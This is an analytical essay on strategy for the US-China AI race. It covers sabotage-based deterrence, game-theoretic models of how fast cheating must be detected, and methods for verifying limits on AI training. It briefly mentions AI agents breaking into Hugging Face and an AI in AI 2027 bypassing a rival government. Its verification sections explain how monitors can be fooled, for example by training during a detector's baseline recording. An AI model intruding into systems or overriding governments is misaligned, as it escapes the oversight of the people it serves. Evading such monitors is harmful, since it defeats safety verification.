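They see three ways to race without much risk of such an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but the case for racing assumes it does. The project might stay secret, which would be very hard at the necessary scale. Or the rival might think it could still win.

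The last of these exceptions causes trouble for a careful frontrunner. A rival that thinks it can win has little reason to attack, but in that case the frontrunner's lead is probably too short to use for safety work. A long enough lead might persuade the rival to strike, so the frontrunner would need to be far ahead without appearing to be. Chinese leaders can also read *AI 2027*, in which the American victory ends with the fall of their government and the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres.

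There is little sign that either government thinks this way at present. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that most reports on Chinese official opinion describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. On this account, Chinese experts do not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching. The danger Katzke and Futerman describe would arise if Chinese leaders came to believe what American advocates of racing already believe.

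### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn this danger into a source of stability. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, any state that bids for sole possession of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state makes the bid.

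The trigger for sabotage is a project that threatens other states' survival, whether or not its makers stay in control. The clearest warning sign is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja say most leading companies are planning for one. A recursion is the most plausible route to a decisive lead, but it could also plausibly lead to a loss of control because people would oversee very little of the work.

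States can respond to a rival's AI project in escalating steps. They begin with espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. They can then turn to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with a training run so that the model turns out badly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, then physical strikes on the data centre itself. In extreme cases, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the milder steps would usually make strikes unnecessary.

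The threat of sabotage should deter racing because frontier AI is easy to damage and hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and rivals could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money and slow it down, which defeats the purpose of racing.

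An agreement requires a careless rival to believe in the danger, or at least to act as if it did. MAIM appeals to a government worried about such a rival because even a rival that thinks the risk of losing control is zero must consider how governments that disagree will respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, however, that the rival must know what those governments believe and take their threats seriously. A developer that considers its project harmless may not imagine that anyone would bomb it.

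### Seeing the trigger in time

Mazarr objects that there is no obvious moment to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, and he doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. David Abecassis, another critic, has nearly the opposite concern. He thinks a recursion might take days or weeks and be over before anyone responded.

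Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Abecassis that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If that proves wrong, states can draw their red lines earlier. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and although they have not said how destructive it would have to be, nobody has taken down the American power grid.

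The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would know about a blackout, while a recursion takes place inside a company's computers and can begin gradually, as people hand over one part of the research after another. Vague lines may still deter a state from approaching them, but they also make it easier for the other side to think that someone has crossed one. Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks between the rivals to clarify the lines, along with inspections and other forms of transparency.

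### Sabotage that fails

Less escalatory forms of sabotage, such as cyberattacks, may not work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars between capable cyber powers, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target. In *AI 2027*, the United States responds to the theft of Agent-2 with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate harm because China has cut its main computing centre off from outside networks. Physical attacks would be a further escalation, and Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack might also be able to block it.

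Sabotage would not stop progress in algorithms and chips either. As these improve, developers will need fewer large data centres, and targets will become harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM could slow AI for a while but not halt it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to gain some years in which states can move to a more stable arrangement with better verification.

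A project that sabotage would probably stop may still be worth attempting. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observe that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked. Suppose success would be worth *V*, the project costs *C*, and sabotage stops it with probability *s*. If the state has nothing else to lose, it gains on average by going ahead whenever (1 − *s*)*V* exceeds *C*. Sabotage that worked 90% of the time would therefore not deter a state that valued success at more than ten times the project's cost. Many advocates of racing would value it at far more, since they think success would bring lasting dominance.

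Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, the others would at least know its intentions and could consider stronger measures. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to delay a rival, but it gives less support to the claim that no state would dare to try.

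Covert sabotage could also increase the danger that concerns both sides. Tampering with a training run might make the rival's model useless, but it might also produce a capable model that its developers understand even less.

### Escalation to war

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would commit both powers to starting a war over ambiguous evidence. Each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", as he and two colleagues put it in an earlier essay. Nuclear deterrence became relatively stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to strike first.

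Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the milder forms of sabotage may stop being available over time. If AI helps developers find spies and repair software, covert sabotage and cyberattacks could stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly suspected a secret training run there.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these objections mostly apply to any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. In their view, a state that feared domination would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed it as a strategy. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leader. MAIM would make such reactions more predictable because states would agree on the steps of escalation in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action to stop Iran's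 nuclear programme.

They are right that the temptation to sabotage would exist anyway, and Katzke and Futerman argue much the same. But a government that adopts sabotage as policy has to prepare for it, such as by placing agents and malicious software inside the rival's systems, and the rival may discover these in peacetime. The comparison with Iran also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that China, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell whether MAIM or an open race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war, and nobody else seems to have a good estimate either.

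### Preparing without racing or sabotage

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would avoid both courses. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of advanced AI, whoever develops it first, by making its own AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race, and it does not restrict the pace of development.

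Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is similar but includes diplomacy. The two powers would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence about AI, keep investing enough not to fall decisively behind, and strengthen infrastructure, cybersecurity and disaster recovery. He expects the coming dangers to be serious but separate, such as an attempt to make a lethal pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own.

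These plans would help against agents like those of 2026, and they have value if every other plan fails. But they are not designed to reduce the chance that a rival loses control, and they would not be enough against a superintelligence. Mazarr thinks a sudden leap to superintelligence is unlikely. In response to critics like him, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research.

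The proposals also conflict with MAIM in practice. Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium would harden and disperse data centres, while Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A frontrunner that wants to win first also needs strong security to protect its model from theft, and the stronger that security is, the fewer quiet ways the rival has to stop it.

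### When each course is better than an agreement

Winning first is the better choice if the rival will not sign an agreement or would very probably cheat, and if the frontrunner has a long, secure lead that it will use for safety work. The frontrunner must also be able to stop or contain the rival's system, and the rival must not attack in the meantime. These conditions are not independent, because a large advantage in computing power would help meet most of them. But public measurements put the gap at months, which does not establish a long, secure lead, and a lead that grew quickly enough to prevent an attack would make AI systems harder to control.

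Even the winner of the race may need an agreement. Unless it can dominate the loser completely, it has to persuade the loser to stop building, and the loser will want assurances about its own survival. In *AI 2027*, the winner settles with the other side's AI because it is strong enough to bypass the other side's government. A frontrunner with a smaller advantage would have to negotiate with the rival's government, which would probably have offered better terms before the race than after it.

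In an emergency, sabotage can work better than an agreement. If a rival refuses to negotiate and is about to begin recursive self-improvement in a few known, poorly protected data centres, a limited cyberattack may delay it by months, which no treaty could do in time. The attacker would need good evidence that the danger was close and some reason to think the rival would not retaliate with something worse.

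To last, deterrence needs much of what an agreement would contain. Each side has to know which projects the other will tolerate and be able to show that its own are among them. Otherwise a state that held back could still be attacked by mistake, and so would have less reason to hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and describe deterrence as an "organic pathway toward cooperation", with sabotage enforcing whatever the states agree. They disagree with treaty advocates partly about the order of events, because they expect wary governments to accept inspections only after each has learned that the other can wreck its project.

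## How quickly cheating must be detected for restraint to last

If a rival breaks an agreement, a government can resort to sabotage, but it can also start racing again, which one-move games leave out. A state tempted to cheat therefore has to consider what its rival will do when it finds out.

Whether restraint lasts can depend on how quickly cheating is detected, as a prisoner's dilemma with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 6 a month to each side, mutual racing 5, and racing against a restrained rival 7. If the game lasts one month, both sides race. If it continues indefinitely and each side responds to cheating by racing permanently, a cheater gains 1 a month compared with mutual restraint until its rival notices, then loses 1 a month. For a state that values next month's payoff at 90% of this month's, cheating is worthwhile if the rival takes seven months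 to notice, but not if it takes six.

### A race in which both sides can change speed

In their September 2026 working paper *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh calculate the longest detection lag at which an agreement of this kind can hold. In their model, two developers each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), which determines how fast their capabilities grow. Safety knowledge, which includes technical research and institutional readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

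Only the more capable developer's position, the frontier, creates danger. There is no risk while safety knowledge keeps up with the frontier. Once the frontier moves ahead, a disaster can occur at a hazard rate that depends on the gap and never falls as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. A pause does not remove the risk at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

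Three more numbers describe what the developers want:

- α is the rate at which a developer's profit grows with its own progress.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's progress. It is smaller than α, so both gain if they advance together.
- *r* is the discount rate. The higher it is, the less a developer cares about later profits.

With α = 2 and β = 1, a developer that races for one unit of time while its rival stands still multiplies its profit by about 7.4, and the rival's profit falls to about 37% of what it was.

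Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean that both developers advance at speed *g*, so that the frontier never gets ahead of safety knowledge. Pacing is a coordinated slowdown, not a halt.

### Three ranges of risk

The results are easiest to follow if the hazard rate is a constant, λ, whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. Racing together makes each developer's profit grow faster than pacing together would, by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but exposes both to the hazard. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both prefer racing to pacing, so no agreement to pace can last.

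The upper cutoff is the value of λ above which a leader does better by slowing down even if its rival always races. By holding the frontier at the safe level for a while, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth but avoids the hazard, so slowing is worthwhile if λ is above (1 − *g*)α. Pacing is then still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria, and what the developers do depends on what they expect of each other.

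With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give a race the same value as the rising hazard does.

In an example in the paper, with these values and an effective hazard of 0.9, whether a leader should slow down depends on what it expects the follower to do. The leader is 0.1 units of capability ahead and exactly level with safety knowledge. If it races at once, its future profits are worth about 0.345 on a scale set by its current profit. If it slows down and the follower catches up and keeps racing, they are worth about 0.340, so a leader that expects this should not slow down. The same formulas give about 0.37 if the follower joins the slowdown after drawing level.

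The leader in this example gives up its lead. That is a lot to ask of the United States, and may be too much if its lead is more than about 0.29. In the model, a leader that far ahead would do better to race than to wait for the follower, even if it fully trusted the follower to slow down afterwards.

Faster safety research favours restraint because developers then give up less growth by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6. As *g* approaches zero, the slowdown becomes a halt and the cutoffs approach 1 and 2. A hazard of 0.9 could therefore sustain a slowdown at *g* = 0.5 but not a halt. This result applies to developers that earn more as they advance. A government content to do without superintelligence would find a halt easier to keep.

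But better safety research does not guarantee restraint. If risk starts at zero and grows in proportion to the frontier's distance from safety, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk, no matter how close *g* comes to 1.

Patience favors restraint if the hazard grows during a race, because a patient developer gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the cutoffs, but it does affect how long the detection lag can be.

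### The longest lag that pacing can survive

So far, each developer sees at once what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays internal for a time *L* before it becomes visible, earns money and creates risk. A developer that secretly speeds up therefore has a period of *L* before its rival can react. The rival then races for good. This threat is believable in the middle range of risk, because racing is the best reply to a rival that has started to race.

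By the time the rival sees the breach, the cheater is (1 − *g*)*L* further ahead than it would have been. Retaliation does not undo this gain, because both sides then move at top speed. The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the cheater would lose more from the race that follows than it gains from the lead.

Comparing the value of pacing with the value of cheating gives *L*\*, the longest lag that pacing can survive. If both developers pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β) = 0.5, so with a discount rate of 3 the value of pacing is 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

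A cheater's profit grows at 2 from its own progress and shrinks at 0.5 from its rival's paced progress. After discounting at 3 and allowing for the hazard, its expected profits decline at a rate of 3 − 2 + 0.5 + λ = 1.5 + λ. Once the rival races too, its progress costs the cheater 1 instead of 0.5, so the rate becomes 2 + λ. The value of cheating is therefore

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *E*)/(1.5 + λ) + *E*/(2 + λ), where *E* = e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*).

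The first part is what the cheater earns before detection, and the second is what it earns afterwards. At *L*\*, cheating and pacing are worth the same, so *B*(*L*\*) = 0.4.

For λ = 0.6, this gives

(1 − *E*)/2.1 + *E*/2.6 = 0.4,

or 0.4762 − 0.0916*E* = 0.4. So *E* is about 0.832, and *L*\* = −ln(0.832)/2.1, or about 0.09.

For λ = 0.9, the equation is

(1 − *E*)/2.4 + *E*/2.9 = 0.4,

or 0.4167 − 0.0718*E* = 0.4. So *E* is about 0.232, and *L*\* = −ln(0.232)/2.4, or about 0.61.

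The same steps give the other values below, including those for a more patient developer with *r* = 1.5:

| Hazard rate | Longest lag if *r* = 3 | Longest lag if *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| 1 or more | any | any |

Monitoring can be slower when the race is more dangerous and restraint can still last, because a cheater exposes both itself and its rival to disaster. At a hazard of 1 or more, a cheater would not gain even if it were never caught. Fast detection matters most when the risk is only just high enough for both sides to prefer a slowdown.

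Nobody knows how long one unit of the model's time would be. If it were a year, the limits at *r* = 3 would be about a month at a hazard of 0.6 and about seven months at 0.9. But a government with that discount rate would value a gain a year away at only 5% of the same gain today, which is very impatient. At *r* = 1.5, it would value the later gain at 22%, and the limits at the same two hazards would be about 11 weeks and 17 months. These numbers illustrate how the limit changes with the hazard and the discount rate, and should not be used to set a deadline for inspectors.

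Faster safety research also allows slower monitoring. At a hazard of 0.6 and *r* = 3, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the longest allowable lag from 0.09 to about 0.28. Greater fear of the rival's progress also allows a longer lag, because retaliation then hurts the cheater more. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 increases the longest allowable lag to about 0.22. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity reduced safety, but the teams in that model moved only once and could not punish each other.

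Quick detection lets an agreement last, but it doesn't ensure that developers reach one. In the version with a detection lag, two developers that start out even may both race at every level of risk, however short the lag is. Neither can make the world safer by slowing down alone, because the danger depends on how far the frontier has advanced, and the other would keep advancing it.

### Seeing that the other side has stopped

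An agreement also requires developers to detect quickly that a rival has stopped. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study developers that cannot restart once they stop. A developer that stops first falls behind, and the risk continues until its rival notices and stops as well. If detection is too slow, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster.

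Here too, developers can tolerate slower news when the hazard is greater. In the paper's example, with λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1, endless racing is an equilibrium if the average lag exceeds 15 units of time. By the same formula, doubling the hazard would raise that limit to 35 units. If news arrives fast enough, both developers always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first. The August revision of *Racing to Ruin* describes the result as a war of attrition, which carries the technology past the point where both would have stopped under perfect monitoring. The expected overshoot is of the same order as the average lag.

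Faster news can do harm if the two sides distrust each other. Suppose that each developer thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. A rational developer might then keep going until it sees proof that the other has stopped, and faster detection makes this waiting cheaper. If both wait, nobody stops. In the July version's example, take a developer that sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational:

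- If the average lag is longer than about 2.3 units, two rational developers can still stop together, because waiting for proof would take too long.
- If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they race to disaster in every equilibrium.
- If it is shorter than about 0.6, stopping first can pay, because a rational rival will soon follow. The paper can then cap the chance that two rational developers race forever. The cap is close to 100% at first, but it falls towards about 30% as detection becomes nearly instant, and more trust would lower it further.

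This result depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent, which gives states so much to lose by going first. They would have less to lose if they could resume after a pause. They could also threaten to resume, which should help sustain an early stop, according to the July version. An agreement that starts with reversible limits would therefore require less trust than one that starts by dismantling laboratories.

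### What the lag means for states

Fudenberg and Koh write about companies that maximise profit and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The mathematics carries over to governments more easily than the meaning of the lag does, because a government has to find out what a foreign laboratory is doing before it can respond.

Outsiders usually learn about a model when its developer releases it, so a state that relied on published tests would detect a breach only after the cheater had trained, tested and perhaps used its new system in secret. A rule that covered only released models would not shorten this delay. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities that also covers internal models, and considers its domestic options promising for international pacing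 too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report progress before release. How two rival governments could accept similar evaluators is a question of verification.

Detection can be slow even when nobody is trying to break a treaty. In 2026, Australia learned of the break-in at its health portal after nearly 12 weeks, and only because OpenAI wrote to report it. A laboratory under orders to hide a project would presumably be harder to catch, although a very large training run leaves more traces than a single agent does.

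In the paper's model, a system creates no risk until its release. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased prototype. If a secret project can go wrong before anyone outside knows it exists, detection fast enough to deter cheating may still come too late to prevent a disaster.

A cheater with stockpiled chips can gain more before it is detected. The model gives both developers the same top speed. If a state had secretly stored enough chips to move at twice that speed, it would gain a lead over a rival keeping to an agreed pace of 0.5 three times as fast as the model allows. Monitoring quick enough for a cheater with known resources could then be much too slow. A government therefore has to know how much computing power its rival could bring into use, as well as what the rival is training today.

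How much a cheater gains before detection also depends on the terms of the agreement. If both sides have agreed to move at half speed, a side that secretly races at full speed for six months gains three months' worth of full-speed progress on the other. Under a halt, it gains six months' worth. A country seven months behind would close a little under half of the gap in the first case and most of it in the second.

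Retaliation takes time too. In the model, the honest developer returns to top speed as soon as it sees the breach. A government would have to judge the evidence, decide to respond and restart its laboratories, while the cheater kept gaining. If the longest tolerable lag is seven months and restarting takes three, only four are left for detection and decision. The August version of *Racing to Ruin* notes that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may be so costly that a stop becomes permanent in practice. Destroying chips would slow cheating but also weaken the threat to race again. To deter cheating with that threat, states would have to keep some capacity in reserve, and each would then worry about the other's reserve.

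### A decisive lead and a disputed hazard

Resuming the race punishes a cheater only if it can still hurt them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead raises profits but never ends the contest. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, however, a state that reached it in secret would have nothing to fear from a rival that resumed racing. The rival would have to detect the cheating early enough to respond before the breakthrough, even if the formula allowed a longer lag. AI that speeds up its own development would shorten the time available, an effect the model leaves out because it assumes a fixed top speed.

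Another difference between states and companies makes restraint easier for states. The companies in the paper lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted the harm to society, as a government should.

The assumption most likely to fail with a careless rival is that both sides know the hazard rate. In the example with *r* = 3, suppose that each government acts on its own estimate. If the first believes the hazard is 0.9 and the second believes it is 0.6, the second will cheat unless the first can detect a breach within 0.09 units of time, compared with 0.61 if both believed it was 0.9. The less a government worries about the hazard, the faster its cheating must be detected. If the second government's estimate is 0.4, it prefers an open race to a slowdown, and even instant detection will not hold it to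 an agreement.

Sharing evidence about the danger could make the rivals' estimates of it more similar, but rivals have reason to discount each other's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes another obstacle. In the model, two laboratories each have private warnings of risk and must decide whether to disclose them and whether to pay for a safety project. The laboratories may be so afraid of losing their place in the race that they demand too much evidence before acting, and even a compelling warning fails to make them cooperate.

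## How compliance could be verified

An agreement can survive some delay in detecting cheating, but each side must eventually learn if the other has cheated. To verify a limit on AI development, inspectors would have to confirm that no party trains a model with more computation than the agreement allows, that declared data centres are used as their owners say, that nobody runs a large undeclared data centre, and that nobody carries out forbidden research.

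Most published schemes deal with training and data centres by accounting for AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), explains that frontier training needs thousands of these chips, which have few other uses. Electricity has too many other uses to be a good guide, and data and algorithms take up too little space. The paper also points out that a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will choose the breach least likely to be detected. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if a party could run a secret one of the same size.

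### Chip production and sales records

Records of production and sales show how many AI chips exist and who bought them. These records are useful because few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They also think a factory for frontier chips would at present be too large and complex to build in secret.

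The records are much less complete for chips already sold. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller companies and unknown buyers hold the others. Koopmanschap and Barten think that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more work. That is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

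Inspectors can check a party's declaration of its chips by asking to see a random sample of them. If the party had secretly moved 5% of its declared chips elsewhere, inspectors who asked to see 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling cannot detect chips that the party never declared.

### Satellite images and power use

Data centres can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building that small. A site with 1,000 such chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller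 ones.

Governments can use satellites today to check compliance without anyone's consent, though a determined violator could build underground or underwater. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Power records have similar limits. Data centres typically draw a high load that hardly varies between day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines. The monitoring side also needs the local utility to cooperate, which a cheating government could prevent. Neither images nor power records show what a known data centre is computing.

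### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could count the chips in AI data centres, look for hidden rooms, install tamper-evident cameras and visit suspicious sites at short notice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear technology to weapons, has done similar work for decades. Krawec (2026) reviews each of the agency's methods as a possible model in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. No international body yet inspects AI data centres in this way.

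An inspector looking at a running rack of chips cannot tell whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, but can be sure that a rack without power is doing neither. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for any site that inspectors cannot otherwise clear. A halt that switches data centres off is therefore easier to verify than a slowdown, in which permitted training continues alongside ordinary business.

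Few people propose switching off all AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts a treaty to halt AI development, but even this treaty would let existing AI services continue. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips, but they would still need a way to tell permitted uses from prohibited ones.

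### Devices that check declared work

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe how to do this without handing over the model. Their scheme uses cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from a file, which fixes the file's contents without revealing them. The check would work as follows:

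1. While a data centre is working, trusted hardware produces commitments to its code, data and results, and the inspecting side receives them.
2. The inspectors later choose some of the work to examine, and the owner sends the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments and apply the agreed tests, which can include rerunning part of the training.
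4. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The commitments could come from security features that some chips already have, or from new devices on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would fingerprint and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Harack and his co-authors say many questions remain open about how difficult it would be to use such devices at scale, how much it would cost and how long it would take.

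Commitments don't cover work that bypasses the trusted hardware. A sensor on the power supply can help detect such work, because undeclared computation still draws current. Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published on 24 November. He clamped a probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model learned the patterns of permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and standing idle) and flagged anything that looked different, without needing examples of forbidden training.

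The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted between periods of permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These are good results for a small experiment. The chip ran a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector. The workloads also did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating text, as it does when serving customers. Earlier in 2026, two other groups built classifiers to recognise training and reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but Kimpson notes that detection fell as low as 43% against some disguises the classifiers had not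 seen. One of the groups restored detection to at least 98% with a second test.

The most worrying weakness in Kimpson's method is the recording of permitted work. If the operator runs forbidden training while inspectors make that recording, the monitor will treat that training as permitted. In one test, adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training at all. There was no visible sign of the problem, because the monitor still recognised undisguised training and raised no alarms on permitted work. Inspectors therefore have to be sure what the chips are doing during the recording, which is what the sensor was meant to establish.

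False alarms are another difficulty. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is manageable for a single chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The rate is unreliable, however, because it is based on only one alarm. Inspectors could ignore alarms that did not occur on many chips at once, since a large training run uses many chips together, but an operator could then hide smaller runs.

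Baker and colleagues propose using sensors to measure the total computation in a data centre and comparing it with what the owner has declared. They warn that this would be imprecise. With a 10% margin of error, the owner of a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide 10,000 chips' worth of work.

In mid-2025 Harack and colleagues judged that rules on computation in data centres could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They thought some devices outside the chip could be ready after several months of concentrated work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They outline a plausible answer to every problem they identify, but expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Kimpson's single chip suggests that much of this research still remained to be done at the end of 2026.

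### Security features in the chips

A chip could also record its own activity. With secure boot, it runs only approved system software, and that software can sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model. Confidential computing, which some leading chips already offer, lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. A chip can also help prove its location by signing a reply to a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

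Such features would give inspectors the most detailed view of what a chip computes, but they have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own technologies of this type and those of its competitor AMD. A state trying to break the chips would have far greater resources than a student and would hold the chips in its own buildings. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after production, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

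Trust between the two countries is also a problem. Beijing would have to believe that American-designed chips contain no hidden functions, and Washington would have to believe the same of Huawei's. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

A stronger version would make chips stop working unless their licence was regularly renewed. This would make even a hidden cluster useless, provided all its chips were of the new type. It would also let whoever issued the licences switch off a rival's AI, so some designs require several parties to approve a shutdown.

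### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

People who work on a project could reveal a violation that instruments do not detect. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is about 94%. With 20 people, it is only 18%. A state that planned to cheat would presumably use the smallest and most loyal team it could, and AI that writes code and runs experiments makes smaller teams possible.

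Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and interviews as almost ready to use, since they need no new technology. They suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Staff would also need to see some of what their employer had told the inspectors in order to notice a false declaration. Even with these measures, an engineer in a secret government project who talked to foreign inspectors would risk at least prison, and much of the protection would have to come from the government that was cheating.

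Governments can gather intelligence on a rival without its consent, and both powers already have agencies that do this. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But intelligence is hard to share without exposing its source, so a government that found a secret data centre might struggle to convince others that it exists.

Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification: whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering, chip features, network devices and sensors. They think each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others. They class satellite images and inspections for hidden clusters only as supplements because these are easier to evade.

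Several layers of verification are better than one only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence each have a 40% chance of exposing a secret project. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 78% of the time. If all three succeed or fail together because the same counter-intelligence can defeat them all, the chance of exposure is still 40%. Instruments are valuable partly because staff secrecy does not affect them in the same way.

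### What inspection gives away

Inspections that reveal enough to show compliance may also reveal enough to harm the inspected side. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman regard this trade-off between transparency and security as the main reason arms control is so rare. Neither side can trust the other without enough transparency, but a state that would have to reveal too much may prefer to pay for an arms race.

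For AI, the information at risk includes the model, the methods used to train it, the military or intelligence work that runs on the same computers, and the location of the data centres. A list of locations would help a government plan the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That is a fair precedent, though a large data centre is much easier to disable than a force of submarines.

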